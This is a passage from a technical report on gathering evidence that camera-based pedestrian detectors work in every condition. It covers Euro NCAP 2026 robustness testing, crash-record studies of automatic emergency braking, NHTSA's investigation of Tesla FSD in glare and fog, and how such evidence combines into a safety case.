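Edited images can still help a team decide which real conditions to look for. With low light at 0.875, ALONSO puts the limit for YOLO11s at a fog intensity of about 0.47, or a visibility of roughly 107 metres. Real encounters in the dark at visibilities between 80 and 150 metres would show whether that limit is correct, and would be more informative than the same number of encounters on clear nights.

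## Trials on test tracks

On a test track, a real car drives towards a dummy pedestrian in real light, and testers see whether it brakes in time. The trial includes much that edited images leave out, such as the car's own headlamps, reflections in the windscreen, the camera's automatic exposure and the brakes. It also avoids most of the labelling problem, because instruments record where the dummy is. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars their safety stars, requires these instruments to be accurate to 3 centimetres.

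A trial tests the whole car, so its result doesn't measure the vision model's miss rate. The car may still brake for a dummy the model misses if the radar detects it, and may hit one the model detects if the software brakes too late. The outcome matters to pedestrians, but it is only indirect evidence about the model, and a manufacturer that changes the radar needs a new trial.

Track trials also involve few runs. The protocol's tables add up to at most about 130 randomly chosen runs per car, excluding repeats, across all types of frontal collision. By the zero-failure arithmetic, showing a failure rate below 1% in a single condition would take 299 independent successes.

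The track must also be dry, with no rain or snow falling and visibility above 1 kilometre. Daytime tests need more than 2,000 lux, and testers may not drive towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. These rules make results comparable between laboratories, but they exclude rain, fog and low-sun glare from the ordinary tests.

### Random checks on a grid of tests

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has scored what it calls robustness. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, explain that makers can tune a system to a few fixed test points, so that it scores well on the track but copes badly with small, realistic variations. The new protocol therefore tests each scenario in three ways:

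- The standard range covers ordinary combinations of speed and impact point, which is the part of the car that would hit the target if nobody braked. It carries about 80% of the score.
- The extended range covers harder combinations, such as higher speeds or a target that would only clip the corner of the car. It carries about 10%.
- Robustness layers change one other thing about a test, such as the light or the pedestrian's speed. They carry the remaining 10% or so.

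The ranges form a grid. For an adult walking out from the near side by day, Euro NCAP uses six car speeds and five impact points, or 30 cells. Before testing starts, the carmaker predicts how the car will perform in each cell, from full avoidance to failure. Euro NCAP then randomly selects cells where the carmaker has claimed some performance, usually three from the standard range and two from the extended range, and a laboratory tests the car in them.

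This is a probability sample of the grid, so exaggerating lowers a maker's expected score. Suppose a car avoids the dummy in 80% of the standard cells and fails completely in the rest. A maker who reports this honestly gets 80% of the points. If the maker instead claims that the car succeeds in every cell, without simulations to support the claim, it has a 51% chance of passing all three checks and getting full marks. One failed check cuts the score to 67%, and two or more cut it to zero. The exaggerating maker therefore gets about 77% on average, slightly less than the honest one.

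The checks are lenient towards cars that behave inconsistently. After a failed run, the maker can pay for two more, and the cell passes if both succeed. A car that performs as predicted in 80% of runs in a cell would pass that cell 93% of the time.

As with the weather settings in the image experiments, the grid's results don't give a failure rate for real encounters.

### Layers the laboratory tests, and layers it takes on trust

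Euro NCAP divides the robustness layers into two groups and checks each group differently. The first group, "decision and control", has five layers. In one, a human driver takes over from the steering robot shortly before the expected collision. The others vary the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or direction. For each scenario, Euro NCAP randomly picks one of the layers for which the maker has claimed good performance, and the laboratory adds it to the standard-range checks. If the car does worse than predicted, the layer fails and the laboratory repeats the run without it. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, such as pedestrians, counts as failed in every scenario with that kind of road user.

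Four of these layers apply when a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. If the maker claims all four and the car is weak in one, that layer has a one-in-four chance of being drawn in each scenario. The maker doesn't know which layer will be drawn, so it has a reason to fix all four.

The second group is about perception, and it contains most of the conditions that matter for a vision model:

- darkness, at 1 lux, for scenarios that otherwise take place only by day
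- glare from a low sun
- glare from the headlamps of a stationary car in the next lane, at night
- rain, fog, and dirt, ice or moisture, all in one layer
- clutter, such as signs, bins and bystanders
- a different arrangement of the objects that hide a pedestrian or cyclist
- a different type of road user, such as a van instead of a car
- a different appearance, such as other colours or clothing

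For these layers, Euro NCAP relies mainly on data from the manufacturer's own driving. It can ask for a track test for darkness, headlamp glare, clutter or hidden road users, but the protocol has no such option for weather, sun glare, type or appearance.

Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) sets out what the maker should send. It has fields for the distance driven, the share of driving at night or on wet roads, the detection rate and the rate of false braking. But makers may leave fields blank if the information is unavailable or commercially sensitive, and there is no minimum detection rate. For each layer and each type of road user, they must supply at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds in which the system classifies the road user correctly. Some loss of performance is acceptable if the function doesn't become completely unavailable and the maker can justify the loss technically.

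Three clips chosen by the maker show that a system can work in a condition, but very little about how often it does. The maker of Model 1 or Model 2, the invented detectors that do badly in low-sun glare, would get three good clips within a few encounters. A detection rate for glare would distinguish the two models, but the template's results table has one rate per data source, not one per condition. Even a maker who filled in every field could therefore report an average that hides poor performance in glare.

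Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" for these layers. They call the arrangement transitional and attribute it to technical limits. That explanation is fair for fog and low sun, which a laboratory can't produce on demand, but less convincing for clutter. A signpost is easy to put beside a track, and Euro NCAP has already published instructions for doing so.

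### Traffic cones and parked cars

The evidence for the layers comes from tests that Euro NCAP's laboratories ran while developing the protocol. They started from ordinary scenarios, such as an adult running across the road from the far side, and changed one detail at a time. They added a speed bump, traffic cones or a parked car, dressed the dummy in a dark dress or a high-visibility jacket, or partly hid the dummy behind a cyclist. They recorded how many runs each change affected in each of four cars.

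Some cars that did well in the ordinary test braked much less effectively after a small change. Palao and colleagues give three examples, none of them unusual on a road: cones along the car's path, a parked vehicle on the near side while a cyclist crossed from the far side, and objects that partly hid a pedestrian. Changes to the target's speed, direction or starting position had large effects more often than changes to the scene, though scene changes had severe effects on some cars.

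Performance also fell when the car had less time to react. In tests where a child steps out from behind parked cars, the point of impact can be the middle of the car's front or a quarter of the way across from the near side. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, the child has walked 45 centimetres less when the car arrives in the second test. A child walking at 5 km/h covers that distance in about a third of a second, and a car at 60 km/h travels more than 5 metres in that time. A detector that recognises the child, but slowly, can therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

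Palao and colleagues describe their research as exploratory and qualitative, and four cars are too few to show how common such failures are among cars on sale. The results do show that a good score at a test point can be a poor guide to performance in nearby conditions. This supports the finding from image experiments that failures can lie between tested settings, and adds evidence from the braking of real cars.

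Euro NCAP's final protocol, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), gives thirteen clutter layouts for pedestrian crossings, with distances to each object. The objects include a dark SUV, two parked bicycles, a row of four bollards, and poles 7, 12 and 23 centimetres thick, but apparently no cones. Because the layouts are published, every laboratory can build the same scenes, but carmakers can also practise on them. A car that handles all thirteen may have learned to ignore clutter in general, or only those arrangements. Testing with a few unpublished layouts would help to show which, but would make results somewhat less comparable.

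In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues describe the project that used records of real crashes to propose many of these layouts. The project team chose variations that testers could repeat reliably on a track. Petersson and colleagues also point out that the 2026 protocol changes only one layer at a time, which limits how many causes of real crashes it can cover. The protocol therefore can't reveal a failure that occurs only when two layers change together.

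### One camera and one radar

When a whole car fails a trial, it is hard to tell whether the fault began in the sensors or in the software that decides when to brake. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured the sensors separately in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. They fitted a saloon with one long-range radar and one production-grade camera that had its own detection software. Robots drove the car through Euro NCAP's car-to-car scenarios, with and without the robustness layers that a track can reproduce. Satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres gave the true position of the target car.

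At each moment, the researchers took the sensor's detection closest to the target and discarded it if it was too far from the target to be the same object. The detection rate is the share of the sensor's outputs that contained a valid detection, calculated separately for each 10-metre band of distance up to 150 metres. The researchers also measured errors in position and speed.

| Change to the test | Camera | Radar |
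|---|---|---|
| Night | Much lower detection rate; larger errors in distance and speed | No significant effect |
| Target car turned at an angle | Lower detection rate beyond 100 metres; larger distance errors closer in | Larger sideways error in one scenario |
| Clutter | No significant effect | Slightly larger distance error in one scenario |
| Different target speed | No significant effect | Slightly larger distance errors in two scenarios |

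Darkness had by far the largest effect. The radar result is expected, because radar emits its own signal and doesn't depend on visible light. It shows how a car could pass a night test even if its camera performs badly at night. That may be safe if the radar reliably compensates for the camera, but the safety claim would then have to cover both.

The clutter result from Perez and colleagues seems inconsistent with the whole-car tests, in which cones and parked cars made some vehicles perform worse, but the two studies tested different things. Perez and colleagues used one camera and a car as the target, which is larger than a pedestrian and easier to distinguish from a signpost. In the whole-car tests, the sensors may also have detected the target normally while the software braked less readily in a busier scene. Neither study can show which explanation is right.

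Perez and colleagues' conclusion that makers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting control software, without buying better sensors, seems too broad. Their camera did much worse at night, and they didn't test rain, fog or sun glare, which they expect to have a significant effect. In crossing scenarios, neither sensor detected the target early enough for a useful comparison, partly because both had a narrow field of view. They also didn't vary the targets' appearance, because detectors learn from real people and cars, and an altered dummy might confuse a detector that would recognise a real person in the same clothes. Dummies therefore limit what any track trial can show about clothing, posture or skin tone.

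### What a failed layer costs

The scoring determines how much any of this matters to a maker. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Ten of the 60 are for pedestrians. In each scenario, the layers that apply share the robustness points equally. Adding up the protocol's figures for pedestrians gives these totals:

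| Condition | Points, out of 60 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry and clear | 5.63 | Predictions checked on the track |
| Night, dry and clear | 3.38 | Predictions checked on the track |
| Low-sun glare | 0.11 | Maker's data |
| Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | 0.11 | Maker's data |
| Headlamp glare | 0.09 | Maker's data, with an optional track test |
| Clutter | 0.09 | Maker's data, with an optional track test |

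The other layers make up the remaining 0.6 points.

A car that can't detect pedestrians at all in low sun loses 0.11 points. Its maker can recover them by improving the daytime pedestrian score by 2%. The same trade-off made Model 2 look better than Model 1. The star rating doesn't prevent this, because the minimum scores for each star apply to crash avoidance as a whole, not to single conditions. Palao and colleagues accept that a car can get a moderate to good rating while showing limited robustness.

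Glare's weight of about 1.1% of the pedestrian points isn't obviously too low, since glare accounted for only 0.5% of encounters in the invented example. Euro NCAP plans to give robustness more weight in later versions, with the next update due in 2029. A failure would then lose more points, but a maker could still choose to fail as long as good results elsewhere can make up for the loss.

Euro NCAP has practical reasons for going slowly. It assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, so adding ten runs per car would mean over 1,200 more runs a year. Ratings also have to be fair, and two laboratories that tested the same car in different natural fog might give it different scores. Palao and colleagues argue that phasing in the layers gives makers a predictable target and Euro NCAP time to learn which tests are repeatable. These are good reasons to keep fog off the track for now, but they don't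 explain why a maker's own evidence about fog needs no minimum detection rate.

Under the protocol, a car earns robustness points in a scenario only if it gets at least half of the standard points there, so a maker can't make up for poor basic braking with clips of good performance in the rain.

The averaging problem applies only partly to night driving, which laboratories test directly and which carries a third of the pedestrian points. But the night tests of pedestrians crossing a straight road use street lighting, and only the tests of a pedestrian walking along the road are unlit. The 1-lux layer adds darkness to turning manoeuvres but not to these crossings, so neither the main tests nor the layers include a person crossing an unlit straight road. Lit and unlit roads need separate strata here, as in the earlier night-time example.

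### Rules that a car has to pass

In March 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, petitioned US regulators to require automatic emergency braking (AEB) that detects pedestrians in the dark. *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) cites an IIHS crash study that found virtually no benefit from existing systems on unlit roads at night, where more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen. IIHS had also tested eight small SUVs on a track at night. Most did badly, but a 2021 Toyota C-HR slowed down substantially. Its result shows that darkness alone didn't make the task impossible with the technology of the time, though not that every car could do the same.

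IIHS later introduced a separate night rating. This removes one form of averaging, because a good daytime result can't raise the night score. But the rating is only information for buyers, so a manufacturer can keep selling a car that scores poorly.

The US legal standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), is stricter. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out its requirement for automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. The standard covers pedestrians at speeds of up to 45 mph and includes tests in darkness. Because it is pass-or-fail, excellent braking by day can't compensate for a failure at night. It therefore has the same form as the robustness claim, with a separate requirement for each condition it covers.

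The rule is not yet binding on makers, and its deadline may move. NHTSA, the agency in charge, issued it in 2024 with a deadline of 1 September 2029 for most makers. In late November 2026 it proposed a delay to 1 September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, The Drive). The delay is still only a proposal, although NHTSA titled its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, and a court challenge to the rule is on hold, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

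NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected and that makers needed time to test it thoroughly. Cathy Chase, who heads a road safety group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Both positions reflect a difficulty with pass-or-fail rules. A strict limit leads makers who can't meet it to press for more time, during which nobody gets the legal protection, while a lenient limit makes a pass weak evidence of safety. A rating can start immediately, because a car that fails part of it just scores lower.

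The two approaches can also be combined, as Euro NCAP's protocol already does in a small way. To earn any points for pedestrian braking, a system must at least warn or brake for a crossing adult at 10 km/h, both by day and at night. A similar entry requirement could naturally cover headlamp glare, which a track can reproduce with a parked car. Until low sun and fog can be repeated on a track, the requirement for those conditions would have to apply to evidence from the road, for example by setting a minimum number of independent encounters and a maximum miss rate.

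## Crash records and investigations of systems in use

Police reports, insurance claims and regulators' files cover conditions that test programmes leave out, such as low sun and fog, which occur regularly on ordinary roads but are hard to arrange on a track. They also involve real people instead of dummies. However, drivers choose their own cars, so those who have the system may differ from those who don't, and nobody counts the pedestrians a car passes safely. Analysts therefore have to estimate from other information how many crashes would have happened without the system.

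### Crash rates per insured year

The IIHS crash study mentioned earlier covers cars from model years 2017 to 2020, so it is now mostly a historical baseline. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) uses models on which automatic braking for pedestrians was optional. The full study, attached to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), covers 1,483 police-reported pedestrian crashes in 18 US states.

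Cicchino first compared crash rates per insured vehicle year, which is one car insured for a year or two cars insured for six months each. Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% lower than the rate of 41.6 for cars without it.

Part of that difference is due to confounding, meaning that the groups differed in ways other than the technology that also affect the number of crashes. Nissans, for example, had high crash rates with or without the system, and they made up about 16% of the insured years without it but less than 4% of those with it. Cicchino used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, to adjust for the car's model and model year, the driver's age and sex, the state, the calendar year and the quality of the headlights. The reduction shrank to 27%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 38%.

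Regression can adjust only for recorded variables. On most of these cars, pedestrian braking came with a more expensive trim level, whose buyers may drive in different places. It often came with high-beam assist, which automatically switches the headlamps between high and low beam. More than 70% of the crash-involved cars with pedestrian braking had high-beam assist, while most of those without pedestrian braking did not. Cicchino couldn't separate the effects of the two systems, and warns that high-beam assist may have inflated the apparent benefit of pedestrian braking on lit roads at night.

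The average also covers many different detectors. The study includes twelve makes, but Hondas and Subarus account for 69% of the crashes, so a poor system from a make with few crashes in the study would hardly have changed the result.

### Rear-end crashes as a yardstick

Insurance records show how long a car was insured, but not how much of that time it spent on dark roads. To estimate effects by lighting, Cicchino used quasi-induced exposure, which replaces the missing mileage with a count of crashes that the technology shouldn't affect, usually those in which another vehicle struck the car from behind. If cars with pedestrian braking make up 30% of the cars struck from behind on dark roads, they probably make up about 30% of the traffic there. If the system had no effect, they should also have about 30% of the pedestrian crashes there. If they have only 20%, the system is probably preventing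 some.

Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, published Swedish counts that show the arithmetic:

| Cars | Hit a pedestrian | Struck from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrian braking | 438 | 1,361 | 0.322 |
| Without it | 1,690 | 4,206 | 0.402 |

Dividing 0.322 by 0.402 gives an odds ratio of 0.80, or 20% fewer pedestrian crashes than expected. The 95% interval for this reduction is about 10% to 30%.

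The method assumes that the system doesn't affect how often cars are hit from behind. Cars that brake for pedestrians usually brake for other vehicles too, and a car that brakes suddenly might be more likely to be hit from behind. If that raised the count of 1,361 by 10%, the true reduction in pedestrian crashes would be 12%, not 20%. Rear-end crashes also measure exposure to traffic, not to pedestrians, so a group of cars that mostly uses motorways would look safer than it is.

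Cicchino's version had 646 pedestrian crashes and 32,050 cars struck from behind, and adjusted for speed limit and turning as well as the factors above. The overall reduction was 25%, close to the result from insured years. The results by lighting were very different from one another:

| Light | Share of the 646 crashes | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 59% | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.91 |
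| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | 30% | 0.67 | 0.44 to 1.01 |
| Dark without street lighting | 11% | 1.32 | 0.75 to 2.33 |

IIHS's finding of virtually no benefit on unlit roads comes from the last row, but the interval there is wide, running from a 25% reduction to more than a doubling, because only about 70 of the crashes happened on unlit roads. Measuring the effect there to within about 20% either way would take roughly ten times as many crashes. The comparison between rows is better evidence that the systems probably did work worse on unlit roads, since the effect there differed significantly from the effect in daylight (p = 0.03), although the size of the difference is uncertain.

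Some of the poor result on unlit roads may come from cars travelling too fast to stop. The systems also showed no benefit at speed limits of 50 mph or more, and traffic on unlit roads tends to be fast. Cicchino estimated the effects of light and speed in separate models, neither of which let the benefit of braking vary with both. An engineer deciding whether to improve the detector or the braking would need trials that varied light and speed independently.

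The average gave most weight to the easier conditions. According to IIHS and HLDI, unlit roads at night accounted for 14% of US pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 36% of the fatal ones. A system that prevented a third of crashes everywhere else and none on unlit roads would therefore prevent 29% of all pedestrian crashes but only 21% of the fatal ones. Cicchino's estimates for serious and fatal crashes are too imprecise to confirm this pattern. The estimated reduction was 21% by insured years and 3% by quasi-induced exposure, and neither was statistically significant.

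Police data also omit many minor collisions. Of the 1,483 pedestrian crashes, 1,381 involved an injury, which suggests that drivers and pedestrians rarely report collisions that injure no one. Cicchino sees no reason why underreporting would depend on whether a car has automatic braking. But if braking makes some collisions too mild to cause injury, those collisions may go unreported, and the analysis would count them as prevented.

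### What newer cars have changed

The best systems in IIHS's track tests were too new to be included in the crash study, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). Systems have probably improved since. In track tests by the motoring organisation AAA, newer cars avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60% of night runs in 2025, up from none in 2019, according to WTOP's *Technology in newer cars is making it a lot safer* (2025). AAA tested only four vehicles, at 25 mph.

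Crash records give less support for an improvement at night. These are the Swedish results for cars of model years 2012 to 2022:

| Condition | Pedestrians hit, with system / without | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 271 / 1,032 | 20% | 8% to 32% |
| Darkness | 166 / 658 | 17% | −1% to 35% |
| Good visibility | 331 / 1,203 | 17% | 6% to 29% |
| Rain, fog or snow | 64 / 300 | 34% | 13% to 55% |

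Amin and colleagues see a benefit in darkness where earlier work saw little or none. The difference may arise simply because their "darkness" combines lit and unlit roads. Combining Cicchino's two night-time estimates in proportion to the crashes in that study gives a reduction of roughly 15% for all darkness, nearly the same as in Sweden. The Swedish result is therefore compatible with systems that still fail on unlit roads. Amin and colleagues suggest that better sensors may explain the difference, but most of the cars in their study are no newer than Cicchino's.

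The large reduction in rain, fog or snow doesn't show that cameras work better in bad weather, because its interval overlaps the one for good visibility and the difference could easily be chance. The category also combines three kinds of weather, so good performance in rain could hide poor performance in fog. The Swedish calculation also doesn't adjust for the driver or the age of the car, although cars with the system are generally newer.

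Injuries were no milder when the car that hit someone had pedestrian braking. Among pedestrians treated in hospital, 12.3% had serious injuries if the car had the system and 11.9% if it didn't. Amin and colleagues suggest that the system either avoids the crash completely or doesn't brake, which would fit a detector that misses some people. But Cicchino points out that braking may mainly prevent slow, mild crashes, which would leave a more severe mix. There were also only 17 serious injuries among pedestrians hit by cars with the system, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit.

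A much larger American study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), found a smaller effect. It was produced by PARTS, a partnership in which eleven carmakers share data with NHTSA, and it linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Cars with pedestrian braking had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles. This figure isn't directly comparable with IIHS's 27%, because the crash types and the cars differ. PARTS also didn't know whether the system was switched on, so the 9% is the effect of having it fitted. A system that prevents 30% of crashes when switched on, but is switched off in a fifth of cars, would appear to prevent 24%.

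Insurance data are even less direct evidence of robustness. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) says that in March 2026 the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, reported 13% fewer property-damage claims for cars with automatic braking. These claims mostly involve damage to other vehicles, so the figure provides little evidence of how well the systems detect pedestrians in any light.

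### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

All these studies compare large groups of cars, whereas regulators investigating a system start from individual crashes and try to find out what went wrong. The investigation most relevant to cameras concerns Tesla, which is not among the eleven carmakers in PARTS. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software meant to recognise when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

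On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, in 2023, the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then it included nine crashes, and the 2023 crash was still the only fatal one. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

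NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the findings that led to the upgrade. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired its view or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

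Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, and it would have made no difference to the other six.

Tesla has made strong public claims about how well its system handles difficult conditions. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released this feature or which cars had it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, lists other statements for Tesla to explain, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a claim in a company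 post that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions".

In the letter, NHTSA requests evidence that could support or refute such claims. It asks for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many correct and incorrect decisions the software that recognises poor visibility made, and how large the underlying datasets were. Those figures would be more useful than a longer list of crashes, because they would include the times the system worked. Tesla had until 12 August to reply and could request confidential treatment for parts of its answer.

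In early December 2026 the investigation still appeared to be open and to cover nine crashes. The latest account, 试驾备忘录's *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), is weak evidence because it is an AI-generated Chinese news item. NHTSA has so far expressed concerns about a possible defect but has not concluded that one exists.

### What nine crashes can and can't establish

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. Nine crashes with FSD on in glare, fog and dust would be 9 per million miles if Teslas had driven 1 million miles that way, but 0.09 if they had driven 100 million. Nobody outside Tesla knows which is closer, and the rate for human drivers in the same conditions is missing too. In its letter, NHTSA asks for mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer would not show how many miles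 were driven in glare. Tesla could estimate part of that mileage from weather records and from the time, place and direction of each drive, which determine where the sun was relative to the car.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A crash in glare might also appear in the files as an ordinary daytime crash unless somebody looks at the video. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn. Autopilot or FSD was reportedly engaged in those three crashes, but this does not show that visibility played a part.

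Crash counts also understate the vision system's mistakes, because a supervising driver corrects many of them. If drivers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous misses, nine crashes would correspond to 900 misses. The proportion they catch is unknown and probably varies with conditions, since a driver looking into a low sun may be unable to see what the camera missed.

Even without a rate, the crashes show that the system can fail in conditions that drivers commonly meet, and that the warning can fail at the same time. The warning failure matters because a maker might defend a weak detector by saying that the car will hand over to the driver. Suppose the detector misses 1% of hazards and the warning also fails 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would happen together once in 10,000 hazards. If glare causes both, they could happen together almost once in 100. The nine crashes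 don't establish the true figure, but they are a good reason not to assume independence.

They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that FSD can operate in all conditions, if operating means operating safely, because one clear counterexample disproves a universal claim. Nine failures could, however, be compatible with a claim that the system misses at most 1% of hazards in glare.

The crashes also don't show that radar would have prevented them. Showing that would require comparing these cars with similar ones that used radar in similar conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which may contain relevant tests. Comparing Teslas from before and after the change in 2021 would be less convincing, because much of the other software changed too.

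### Software that changes during the count

The FSD crashes involved more than one version of the system. In 2024 an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Release notes from December 2024 mention better handling of blocked cameras, and the photon-counting claim followed in 2025. Version 15, released in November 2026, changed how FSD controls speed in bad weather, according to 试驾备忘录. A crash rate for the whole period would average over these versions and might not be accurate for any of them.

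Counting only the newest version solves that problem but leaves very little data. Suppose the old version had nine crashes in 10 million miles of poor visibility, or 0.9 per million. By the zero-failure arithmetic used for test mileage, the new version would need about 3.3 million crash-free miles in poor visibility to show that it is better. If poor visibility makes up 0.5% of driving, the fleet would have to drive about 670 million miles in total, and Tesla might release another version before then.

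Comparing crashes before and after an update can mislead, because the weather changes too. In many places, an update released in spring will be followed by months with less fog and fewer commutes into a low sun, so crashes in poor visibility would fall even if the update did nothing. Comparing the same months in different years helps, as does releasing the update to a random half of the fleet first. A random split would remove most of the confounding, because the weather, roads and drivers would be similar in both halves. If the update is a safety fix, though, the company would have to justify making the other half wait.

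The same issue affects the studies of automatic braking, only more slowly. By the time Cicchino had enough crashes to draw conclusions about unlit roads, carmakers were already selling better systems. Crash records are therefore best for evaluating technology that has been on the road for several years, but regulators usually have to decide about new technology.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

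Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, rejects photographs whose quality is too poor for it to grade. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the results from eleven clinics in Thailand where nurses used the system. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs.

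Lighting was one cause of the poor images. Pupils open wider in the dark, which makes the retina easier to photograph, but only two of the eleven clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. The 21% covers poor images of every kind, so it doesn't measure the effect of lighting alone. Still, a test on good photographs would not have shown how often the clinics failed to take one.

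Rejecting images is safer than guessing, but accuracy measured only on accepted images can overstate how many diseased eyes the system finds. If it found 90% of diseased eyes among the images it accepted, and disease were equally common among the rejected ones, it would find only 71% of all diseased eyes on its own. The remaining patients depend on a specialist, and those whose images were rejected might have to travel to see one. A report on such a system therefore needs to give both the accuracy and the rejection rate, preferably for each clinic or lighting condition.

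When an image is rejected in a clinic, staff have time to take another or refer the patient. A car that loses its view at 60 mph has a few seconds at most, so recognising the problem helps only if the car or driver can still respond. NHTSA's engineering analysis therefore focuses on whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver with enough time to react (NHTSA, 2026).

### Driverless fleets

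Driverless taxis should provide cleaner data than supervised cars because no driver decides when to switch the system on or steps in when it makes a mistake. The company can also record every mile and every software release. However, the Waymo figures cited earlier break down miles by city, not by light or weather.

Crash rates by city are a poor substitute for crash rates by operating condition. A foggy city and a sunny one also differ in their streets, traffic and number of pedestrians, so a higher crash rate in the foggy one might have nothing to do with fog. A low average crash rate for the whole fleet doesn't show that the cars are safe in every condition either. If a company suspends its service when fog becomes dense, its cars will have few or no crashes in dense fog because they don't drive in it.

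A company could publish crashes and miles for each combination of light, weather and software version, and the periods when it suspended service. Comparing those rates with human drivers would still be difficult, because nobody records how many miles people drive into a low sun. Quasi-induced exposure could also help here. For driverless and human-driven cars in the same conditions, it would compare how often the cars hit pedestrians with how often they are hit from behind by other vehicles. This would require police reports that record glare, and a check that driverless cars don't brake in ways that lead other drivers to run into them. Cicchino's three lighting categories didn't separate out glare, so any crashes in low sun were counted mostly as daylight crashes, and the systems appeared to work well in daylight.

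## Combining and reporting the evidence

Random samples, calibration, edited images, track trials and crash records each support a different part of the claim that a detector meets its requirement in every condition. A safety case joins them into one structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a pedestrian detector, the argument could have seven parts:

| Part of the argument | Main evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
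|---|---|---|
| The list of conditions covers the domain | Published taxonomies, slice discovery | Many real encounters fit none of the named conditions |
| The miss rate in each condition is within its limit | Random sample of real encounters | An upper bound above the limit |
| Labels and records of conditions are accurate enough | Relabelling, light meters, a second sensor | Labellers overlooked enough people to use up the margin |
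| Cameras in use match the cameras tested | Calibration, regular depot checks | A change larger than the detector tolerates |
| No narrow failure hides inside a condition | Edited and simulated images, confirmed on real ones | A confirmed failure between tested settings |
| A detection leads to a stop in time | Track trials | Late braking after a correct detection |
| All of this stays true after release | Field records | More failures than the test results allow |

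The overall claim fails if any one part fails, and strong evidence for one part can't make up for weak evidence for another. A million sampled encounters are little help if the supplier has since changed the lens. Even if each of the seven parts has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 35%. A developer with a 95% upper bound on the miss rate can't claim 95% confidence that the car is safe, because the bound allows only for sampling error in the second part.

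### When the evidence disagrees

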